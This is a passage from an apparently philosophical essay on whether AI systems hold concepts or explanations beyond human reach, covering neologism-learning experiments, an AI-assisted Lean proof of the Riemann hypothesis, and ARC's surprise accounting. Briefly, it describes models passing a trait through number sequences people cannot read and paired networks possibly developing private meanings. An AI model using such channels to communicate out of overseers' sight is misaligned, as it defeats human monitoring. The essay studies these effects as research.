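Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only concepts that had passed the machine filter, so their results belong in the first two rows. The second row is the interesting one for anyone looking for alien concepts. The results give no reason to think that the five concepts on which scores didn't rise, which seem at first to belong in that row, were any harder for a human to learn than the other eight. A score out of four depends heavily on luck. If every lesson worked equally well and raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25 to 47 per cent, the overall figures, scores would still stay level or fall for about 38 per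 cent of concepts, which is five out of thirteen.

### What a successful lesson is evidence of

One reply to the circularity objection is, correctly, that the concept was found only in the machine before the lesson, and that people learning it afterwards doesn't change this. In the same way, the Chinese knew how to make porcelain before Europeans did, even though Europeans later learned. The reply shows that a teachability test can help people find knowledge that was new to them, provided there is independent evidence that it was new. It doesn't help anyone looking for concepts that will stay out of reach, because it applies only to concepts people have learned.

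Another reply is that being learnable is evidence that a concept is real, not part of what makes it real. If someone studies a few examples and then succeeds on new ones, the examples probably have something in common, but they may have something in common even if nobody succeeds. Similarly, people who can't hear a dog whistle would be wrong to conclude that it made no sound. On this view, alien concepts are possible, but the human test can't detect them.

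Schut and colleagues can't quite use this reply as it stands, because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge and treat teachability as a key aspect of one. If teachability is part of the definition, something that nobody can learn isn't a concept. But they allow the learner to be a person or another AI agent, so the most promising reply is to let a machine play the part of the dog. The first premise of the objection then requires only that some pupil, human or not, learn the concept, so an alien concept could pass.

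AlphaZero's earlier versions were pupils of this kind. Using them makes the test of teachability independent of human abilities but not of AlphaZero's, because each pupil had the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training. If AlphaZero represents a chessboard in peculiar ways, its earlier versions may share them, and may learn something easily for that reason alone. A network with a different design would be a better test. The pupils also only had to choose the same moves as the teacher, which a pupil can do without anything we would call grasping why those moves are good.

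### New words for machine concepts

The reply is more persuasive if machines can pass concepts to one another, or describe them to us, in settings less like teaching an earlier version of the same program. Research on coining words for machine concepts offers a way to test this. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines categorize the world differently, so human words are misleading labels for what a network has learned. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to cheerful and gloomy reviews will want to call it a "sentiment" neuron, and may then assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would be a reminder that it probably doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", using "alien" to mean roughly "machine-only".

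They consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new idea at greater length. They accept that this may be possible but think it would be impractical, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. They also accept that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They think a word can succeed with people only if its concept lies just a little beyond what its users already understand. An alien concept could have a name, just as "P" names McGinn's missing property of the brain, but on their view that name would not be a good word.

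Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust only the new word's list until prompts containing the word produce responses of a certain kind. This is usually done to teach a machine a human concept. *Concept Tokens* (2026), for example, describes training one new word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a text about an invented tower that the model could not have known about.

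Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried the opposite direction. They had a model called Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word, good<sub>m</sub>, on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for an "extremely good<sub>m</sub>" response produced answers that Gemma scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good<sub>m</sub>". When the researchers read some of the responses, they noticed that the good one used effusive, rich language and the bad one was a refusal to answer. These ordinary English descriptions may capture most of what Gemma's scores depend on or very little of it, and nobody tested whether a person who had read them could predict Gemma's scores for new responses.

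Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by asking the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. They had trained one word to produce single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, without the new word, cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and told the reader to repeat. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4, although the researchers had trained the new word only in Gemma.

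Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they steer models in a way that makes little sense to people. The example of "lack" doesn't show that machines share a concept humans don't have, since brevity is a familiar concept and the researchers chose it themselves. Only the connection between the word and the concept is strange, and anyone can learn it in a few seconds. The example gives the machine-pupil reply some support, because a second machine responded to the word in the same unexpected way as the first. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have picked up the same associations from similar training.

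Some of the other synonyms look like traces of a starting word that training did not remove. The researchers had to start each new word from the numbers that represent an existing one, and for four of their seven concepts they used "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled" for the word trained to produce flattery, "tiny" and "little" for the word trained to produce wrong answers, and "solitary" and "lone" for the word trained to make the model say "like" more often. At least one of these synonyms does have an effect, since asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced a quarter of the extra flattery in the training examples. But a synonym that seems to show a machine's strange idea of flattery may be partly due to the researchers' choice of starting word.

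Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word to make the model Mistral write for young schoolchildren. When asked what the word meant, Mistral occasionally invented terms such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model produced these terms by mistake while attempting to output the new word, which it had rarely encountered in a response. If so, the invented terms are not evidence that the model was naming a concept of its own.

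Longer descriptions worked much better than synonyms and nearly as well as the new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma a series of questions about each new word, had Gemini summarise the replies as a paragraph of instructions in plain English, and used the instructions in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change in behaviour, the instructions 83 per cent, and the first synonyms 25 per cent. All seven concepts were already human ones, so the results are little evidence of whether English would be enough for others.

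An instruction can also produce the right behaviour without correctly describing the concept. The instruction for wrong answers said to be unhelpful and brief, to misspell words, and often to reply with a random string of characters. It produced even more wrongness than the training examples had. Yet the original concept was giving incorrect answers, which a model can do politely, at length and with perfect spelling. Someone who read the instruction as an explanation would misunderstand what the word had come to mean.

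A similar problem affects a newer technique that uses a machine as the reader. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes systems, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one network turns another's internal state into an English description and a third tries to recover the state from the description alone. If the third succeeds, the description must have kept much of the information. But the writer and the reader train together, so they could come to rely on phrases that mean something different to them than to us, as "lack" does. A successful reconstruction would show that the reader network understood the text, in whatever sense a network can, but whether a person understands it would have to be tested separately.

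Machines can learn from examples in which people see nothing. Park and colleagues mention an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model to generate numbers imbued with a love of owls. A second model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference. According to Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, such transfers take place between models of the same family. By the standard of the table, the second model learned and a human reading the numbers presumably would not, yet a love of owls is a familiar concept. People just cannot read the code in which these related models passed it on. A concept that a network teaches to an earlier version of itself might be out of our reach for the same uninteresting reason.

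The best candidate for a machine-only concept in this work is what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "likely". They trained Gemma on responses to which the stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. When they used the new word to ask for a likely answer, Gemma gave one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it had only a few examples in the prompt. Gemma seems to have learned from another model a concept that people have no intuitive feel for.

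Much of what it learned may still be brevity. When the researchers used their new word for "short" instead, 72 per cent of the answers were likely, slightly more than when they asked for likely answers. But it must have learned more than brevity, because asking for answers that were both numerical and likely gave a likely answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when they asked only for answers with plenty of numbers, even though only 4 per cent of the answers to the combined request were short.

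Nobody has reported giving people the same lesson. Volunteers could study pairs of responses with the more likely one marked, then try to pick the more likely response in new pairs of equal length. Even if they failed where several unrelated networks succeeded, they would lack only the ability to recognise a likely response themselves. They could still state exactly what "likely" means and check any answer by running Gemini.

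## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians could likewise check an answer to the most famous problem in their subject without understanding it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Computers had checked every step by the next day. But the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said soon afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

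### Primes and zeros

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many there are below a given number. It predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the formula's error can become.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which we can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over the primes p:

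ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … = the product of 1/(1 − p<sup>−s</sup>) over every prime p

Because of the product, facts about the function are also facts about primes. These formulas work only for some values of s, but Riemann extended the function to nearly all complex numbers. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, and can be drawn as a point on a plane. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, which is easy to show, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis states that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. Maier (2026) says in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For primes below x, the gap could not grow much faster than the square root of x, which is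 a thousand when x is a million.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to the American Institute of Mathematics' *The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, this is the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that help count primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 3.

Knowing that these claims are true is useful in itself. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only if the generalised hypothesis was true. People can now rely on the test without following any of Alpöge's proof.

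### What the computers checked

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps for a person to check, so a computer does it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel, a small program at Lean's centre. The kernel confirms that each step follows by the rules, which requires no understanding of what a prime number is for.

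A proof can pass the kernel and still not prove the theorem people wanted. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, the kernel would have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had described the tests that AI-written Lean code needs to pass. The formal statement must match the one mathematicians have in mind, and the code must compile, prove that statement, and not exploit a fault in the kernel.

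The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions satisfactorily. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement was added to the library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

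Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on university computers. The code filled 175,187 files, and its theorems relied on nearly 1.5 million smaller results and definitions, but no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. At 17 million lines, it was probably longer than all the Lean code humans had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No paper accompanied it. Alpöge's versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

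### How far people have got

On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well mathematicians had digested them, with this one last. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but added that there was at least a human author to ask. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts an argument from a simpler setting, but he says that Claude outpaced him towards the end and that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics the proof uses.

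Other people have worked out its overall shape. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. A certain running total over the primes, measured against its expected value, stays below a limit only slightly larger than the square root of x. The proof establishes this for long stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes. A stretch that starts at a million runs to a billion.
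2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so there are no zeros to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound like the one in the first stage, then reduces that bound to thirteen numbered statements in classical terms. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, but it works through the simplest case of the construction in full. A number theorist with this guide could see how the theorem follows from the thirteen statements without knowing why all thirteen are true.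 On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. So Buzzard's remark was a fair summary, but some people already understood a good deal.

None of this suggests that the proof contains alien concepts. Tony Zador, who says he is no mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Lean also requires an explicit definition for every term. The obstacle to understanding the proof seems to be mostly its size, together with the number of specialisms a reader would need, whereas McGinn thought the obstacle to explaining consciousness was the type of problem and not its size.

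### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians had argued about computer proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have to be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would contain at least one of well over a thousand specific arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The strategy is easy to follow, but nobody could work through all the arrangements by hand.

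In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changes what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read one from beginning to end and confirm that it was right. To believe this theorem, they had to trust a computer's output, which made the proof partly an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept results because a genius called Simon says he has verified them, and asked how trusting a computer is different.

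Nobody had to take Claude's word for the Riemann proof, because anyone with enough computing power could run a checker or write a new one. The Martians in Tymoczko's thought experiment have no such check on Simon. Still, Tymoczko was right that the evidence for the proof is partly evidence about machines. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, value proofs because a person can in principle check one alone, but no one can check 17 million lines without trusting a computer.

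The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how we find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. That seems right, because a valid argument does not become invalid when it gets too long to read. But Teller's point does not settle whether a proof that no one can survey explains anything.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that few people doubted the four-colour theorem after its computer-assisted proof. He thought the proof bothered them because they wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true. He observed that people who get a computer to print the first 10,000 primes often discover that they did not want a list.

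De Toffoli and Duede (2026) build on this in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can share and use, and they argue that a genuine proof must be both. A readable argument can certainly fail as a logical proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. But when De Toffoli and Duede deny that a checked answer is a solution, they are mostly deciding how to use the word "solution", as Chirimuuta did with "explanation", and Miller's test works whichever word we choose.

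### When a proof explains

A proof that people can survey does not necessarily explain why its theorem is true. The philosopher Marc Lange discusses an example from a calculator's keypad in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014). Reading the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and writing them forwards and then backwards, gives a six-digit number such as 123321 or 753357. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

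One proof is to do sixteen divisions. A child could survey it, but it makes the result look like a coincidence. Another proof uses the fact that the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. Then the number is

111,111a + 12,210d = 37 × (3,003a + 330d)

Both proofs are valid, but Lange holds that only the second explains the result. The theorem is striking because all sixteen numbers share a property, and the second proof derives this property from another one they share. Lange also thinks that if nothing about a theorem is striking, it makes no sense to ask which of its proofs explains it. His account is therefore partly pragmatic, since what strikes people depends on their interests.

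The Riemann hypothesis is striking because it places infinitely many zeros on one line. Long before 2026, computers had found trillions of them there, much like the sixteen divisions, except that there are infinitely many cases. The mirror symmetry in the third stage of the proof partly explains the pattern. Given that there are no zeros on the right, the symmetry explains why there are none on the left, and so why the rest lie on the line in the middle. It does not explain why there are none on the right, which depends on the difficult first stage.

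### What the seventeen million lines contain

So does the checked proof explain the theorem, contain an explanation that nobody has fully extracted, or only certify that the theorem is true?

Computer checking certifies only that the proof is valid. A kernel would accept the sixteen divisions as readily as the algebra, so its acceptance doesn't show whether a proof explains. People have to examine the argument to find that out, and their findings so far favour the second answer. The proof has an outline that specialists can follow, rather than a vast list of cases, and one part of it already explains something. It also treats the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions by the same method.

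The first stage could still end in two ways. Number theorists may discover that the running total stays below its limit because of a feature shared by all the theta lifts, and that most of the 17 million lines only confirm that feature. The code would then have contained an explanation from the start. Or they may understand every line and find dozens of unrelated estimates that happen to combine in the right way. They would then know why each step was valid and could survey the whole proof, but on Lange's account it would still not explain the theorem. They would have to look for another proof or accept that there may be no explanation to find.

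Suppose the code contains an explanation. Nothing causes the zeros to lie on a line, so a defender of the ontic account would need to say that one mathematical fact can hold because of another. The reason the hypothesis is true would then have existed long before anyone proved it, and the code would record that reason. On the epistemic account, the code could already count as an explanation, because a team with good tools and enough years could gain understanding from it. These positions are compatible, so this case divides the two sides less than the brain simulation did, where no amount of help would have produced understanding.

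But readers can't extract the explanation just by translating the code. They also have to work out which steps matter, because the code doesn't mark them, and make sure that what they write down is the same argument. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of another AI result, OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. If an AI system wrote a clear account of Alpöge's argument, the Lean checks would not guarantee that the account was accurate, so readers could understand it perfectly and still be wrong about why the code works.

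### A shorter proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. According to Rubinstein, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. His checks on the compact edition all succeeded, and six kernels accepted it.

At forty lines to a page, the first version would fill 425,000 pages and the compact edition 1,900. A few specialists could read 1,900 pages, so the proof may have gone from unsurveyable to surveyable in five days. The cut also shows that more than 99 per cent of the original lines were unnecessary for proving the theorems. Craver wanted an explanatory text to include only what is relevant, and by that standard the new version is a great improvement.

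A shorter proof does not necessarily explain more. Some researchers treat a shorter proof about a neural network as a sign of a better explanation, but in Lean a single command can tell the computer to search for a long run of steps, so the code can get shorter while the argument stays just as complicated. One such command could try all sixteen keypad numbers, and it would be shorter than the algebra that explains them. Sernau's two editions also suggest that shorter is not always more explanatory, since the one meant for reading is about four times as long as the other.

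McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that mathematicians will put more effort into giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Whether the rewritten version is closer to the right proof depends on what people can do after studying it. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but no product over the primes. Some of its zeros lie off the line, so Alpöge's argument must break down for that function, presumably somewhere in the first stage. A number theorist who could find where it fails, and explain the role of the primes there, would understand much of why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

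## A logic circuit explained and scored in bits

Mathematicians have to read at least part of the Riemann proof to find out whether it explains its theorem. In 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a way to grade explanations that doesn't require anyone to read them. ARC looks for ways to stop powerful AI systems from acting against people's intentions. It hopes that computers will one day find explanations of neural networks automatically, which would require a score for them to optimize. ARC calls the method surprise accounting, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a small logic circuit.

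The unit of surprise is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads gives one bit, ten heads in a row give ten, and in general an event with probability p gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/p). The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation depends on how many things about the system had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to fit. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower sum of the two is better, so a detail is worth including only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

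### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In its top half, four gates each combine two of the inputs, two more gates combine the results, and a seventh combines those. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the two halves. Each gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one of them is. Some wires into the gates carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

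Someone with no explanation can only treat each output as a coin toss. The empty explanation takes 0 bits, and each of the 256 outputs, all TRUE, takes one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

It helps to know that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit if ANDs and ORs are equally likely. An OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time with random inputs. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75, so 256 of them take 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. With the 1 bit for the gate, the total is about 107.25 bits.

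The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each of the 8 pairs carries a NOT. In the 7 later pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both do or neither does. Stating these 15 facts takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation's total to 16.

Because of this pattern, corresponding inputs to the first gates are always opposite, a correlation of −1. If one of the two corresponding gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If both gates are the same kind, their outputs agree on half the inputs, as unrelated outputs would. Someone who assumes the gates are random therefore expects the correlation to halve at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the final OR. Two unrelated inputs would both be FALSE with probability 0.25. The slight tendency to differ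 reduces this to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits, which brings the total to 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating these 7 facts takes 7 bits. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". So if a top gate outputs "p and q", its counterpart outputs the opposite, "not p, or not q". The next gates receive opposite inputs and again give opposite outputs, all the way to the end. The final OR therefore receives some value and its negation, one of which must be TRUE.

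| What the explanation mentions | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The final OR and the patterns of NOTs, ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it makes up most of the final explanation. The score is more useful for judging finished explanations than intermediate steps.

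The 23-bit account leaves no surprise because it proves that the output is always TRUE. A proof that takes fewer bits might exist, but Hilton had built the circuit and knew there was no more structure to find, barring a fluke. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two with an OR.

The 23 comes from counting the circuit's two-way choices. A circuit of this shape has 15 gates and 30 wires, each with one such choice, for a total of 45. The 21 choices in the top half were free, and they determined the 21 matching choices in the bottom half. The last gate also had to be an OR, and its two wires had to match, which brings the number of choices that were not free to 23. The remaining choice, whether those two wires both carry a NOT or neither does, makes no difference. A random circuit would therefore fit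 the pattern about once in 8.4 million tries. This is exactly as much as the explanation leaves to chance, and ARC takes such a match as a sign that there is no better explanation to find.

### Proofs about 151 small networks

ARC also funded a study that graded explanations of real but tiny networks by turning them into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible lists. The researchers found that the networks use a simple method. Each network gives every number a weight about 3.4 times what it would give the next number down, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates.

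They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each guaranteeing that a network gets at least a certain share of lists right. Three examples show how much these proofs vary.

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Split the network into its parts and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
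| Use the full account of the network's method | 2 million | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about its structure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these dimensions, but they also guaranteed less, because the account does not match the networks exactly and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever it leaves out.

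Understanding the network could make up some of the loss. For example, the researchers knew that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with some of their inputs. Without a trick that exploits this, the guarantee in the last row would have been 34.9 per cent for about the same number of calculations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the account more closely. So a short proof with a good guarantee is evidence that someone has understood the network, at least on this toy task. But Gross and colleagues had already worked out the network's method by ordinary means, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

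Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that gave inconsistent explanations of the same kind of network. The networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two accounts of such networks into proofs. One account guaranteed nothing, while the paper's own account gave a useful guarantee for most of the networks. In one example the guarantees were 0 and 100 per cent. That is a strong reason to prefer the successful account, though someone might find a better way to turn the other into a proof.

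In all this work, people had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in every layer of the original network using one shared list of features. So far this method gives useful guarantees for single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because features affect one another, and describing each feature separately leaves out those interactions.

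### Explanations that people can revise

ARC does not expect proofs to work for large networks. Gross and colleagues had already run into the main difficulty. When they simplified several parts of a network separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the guarantee was worthless.

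To do better, they would have had to prove that the errors do not add up in a systematic way, and it is notoriously hard to prove that a pattern is absent. When Hilton wrote, for example, nobody had proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0, although everyone expected it. ARC therefore reverses the burden of proof. In what it calls a heuristic explanation, one assumes that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, makes a best guess from the structure found so far, and revises the guess if more structure is found. The 107-bit accounts of the circuit are heuristic explanations. ARC has also written one for the networks that pick the largest number, and the estimates from it are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs.

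In June 2026 a researcher at ARC used as an illustration the question of how many numbers below 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. A natural guess is half, as if a coin toss decided each case. With real coins, the imbalance between heads and tails after x tosses would be roughly the square root of x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the imbalance for prime factors grows hardly any faster than that, so Alpöge's proof now guarantees what the coin comparison had long given people reason to expect. Mathematicians had the heuristic explanation long before the proof, and they may still find the heuristic easier to understand.

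A heuristic explanation can also be badly wrong. Someone who had noticed only the final OR would have expected about 64 of the circuit's 256 outputs to be FALSE. The 106 bits of remaining surprise showed clearly that there was more to find, but Hilton could calculate them only because he knew all 256 outputs. Nobody can list every output of a large network, so similar errors on untried inputs may go unnoticed.

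### Zip files, recipes and lookup tables

Surprise accounting is one of several ideas that link explanation to compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands something better than another if they can produce more of the useful information about it from a smaller store of accurate information. He recalls a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one line in the middle. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and a few rules, and rebuilds the rest.

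But many compressions explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original but does not generally help anyone understand it. Zipping the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would not help anyone understand why the zeros lie on a line. In ARC's more extreme example, a short program containing the rules of the game and the training method, together with the random numbers used in training, could recreate AlphaZero exactly. This may be the shortest complete description of the network, but a grandmaster who wanted to know why AlphaZero retreated its bishop to e3 would learn nothing from it without repeating the training.

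Wilkenfeld anticipates this kind of objection: a student could shorten a proof by noting that some symbol occurs many times in a row, and would understand it no better. He replies that his account is about people, that hardly anyone could store a proof that way, and that the compressions people find useful are mostly the ones that bring understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly restrict explanations to compressions that help someone understand. Both answers exclude the zip file, but they do so by making explanation depend on an audience, which a score in bits seemed to make unnecessary.

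Surprise accounting has a different defence, because it scores explanations of why a *particular* system behaves as it does. The shortest summary of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which is accurate and complete but doesn't explain why these gates produce them. Similarly, "it adds" may accurately summarise a network's answers to two-digit sums, but if the network has memorised them all, that summary doesn't explain how it produces them.

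Suppose a network has memorised the random four-digit PINs of a thousand people. Each PIN contains about 13 bits of surprise, so no account of the network's answers can do much better than a list of them all. ARC accepts that if nothing has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, then the lookup table is "good enough".

That seems right for the PINs. If someone asks why the network answers 4071 for Anna, we can only say that it stored that number for her. Lange would add that nothing about the thousand answers is striking, so there is no further question to ask. But "good enough" here means only that nobody can do better. The complete record of the startled woman's nerves would also count as good enough if no shorter account existed. Surprise accounting can show that researchers have no better explanation to look for, but that doesn't show that they understand the one they have.

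*Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's work as a bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC also expects these explanations to predict a program's behavior more efficiently than running the program on a sample of inputs. This makes the bet bolder, since it would be very safe if any unbeaten lookup table counted as a good explanation.

### Where the prices come from

The circuit also shows how hard it is to judge an explanation without any reference to an audience. Someone could "explain" the circuit by listing all 45 choices of gates and NOTs. Every output follows from that list by logic alone, so a perfect reasoner with the list would find no output surprising. The list would score 45 bits, much better than the two 107-bit accounts, but a bare wiring diagram seems to explain less than they do.

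ARC can avoid this result because it also counts the times an explanation works out "for no apparent reason". A person who got from the wiring diagram to the conclusion by trying every input would see that happen 256 times. But the reason might be apparent at once to a mind that could take in the whole diagram. ARC describes the relevant probabilities as the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The gambler is an audience for the explanation, though it need not be human. If its computing power were unlimited, nothing in mathematics could surprise it, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

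The number of bits an explanation takes also depends on what the gambler expects. Noticing the final OR takes 1 bit only if gates are equally likely to be ANDs or ORs. With four equally common kinds of gate, each fact about a gate would take 2 bits, and the 23-bit explanation would take 31. Suppose the circuit came from a factory where half the circuits consist of a random subcircuit and its negation, joined by either an AND or an OR. For a gambler who knew this, noticing the negation would take 1 bit and noticing the final OR another, so the same explanation would take 2 bits. It would still be the best account in the table, but the circuit itself doesn't determine whether the explanation takes 2, 23 or 31 bits.

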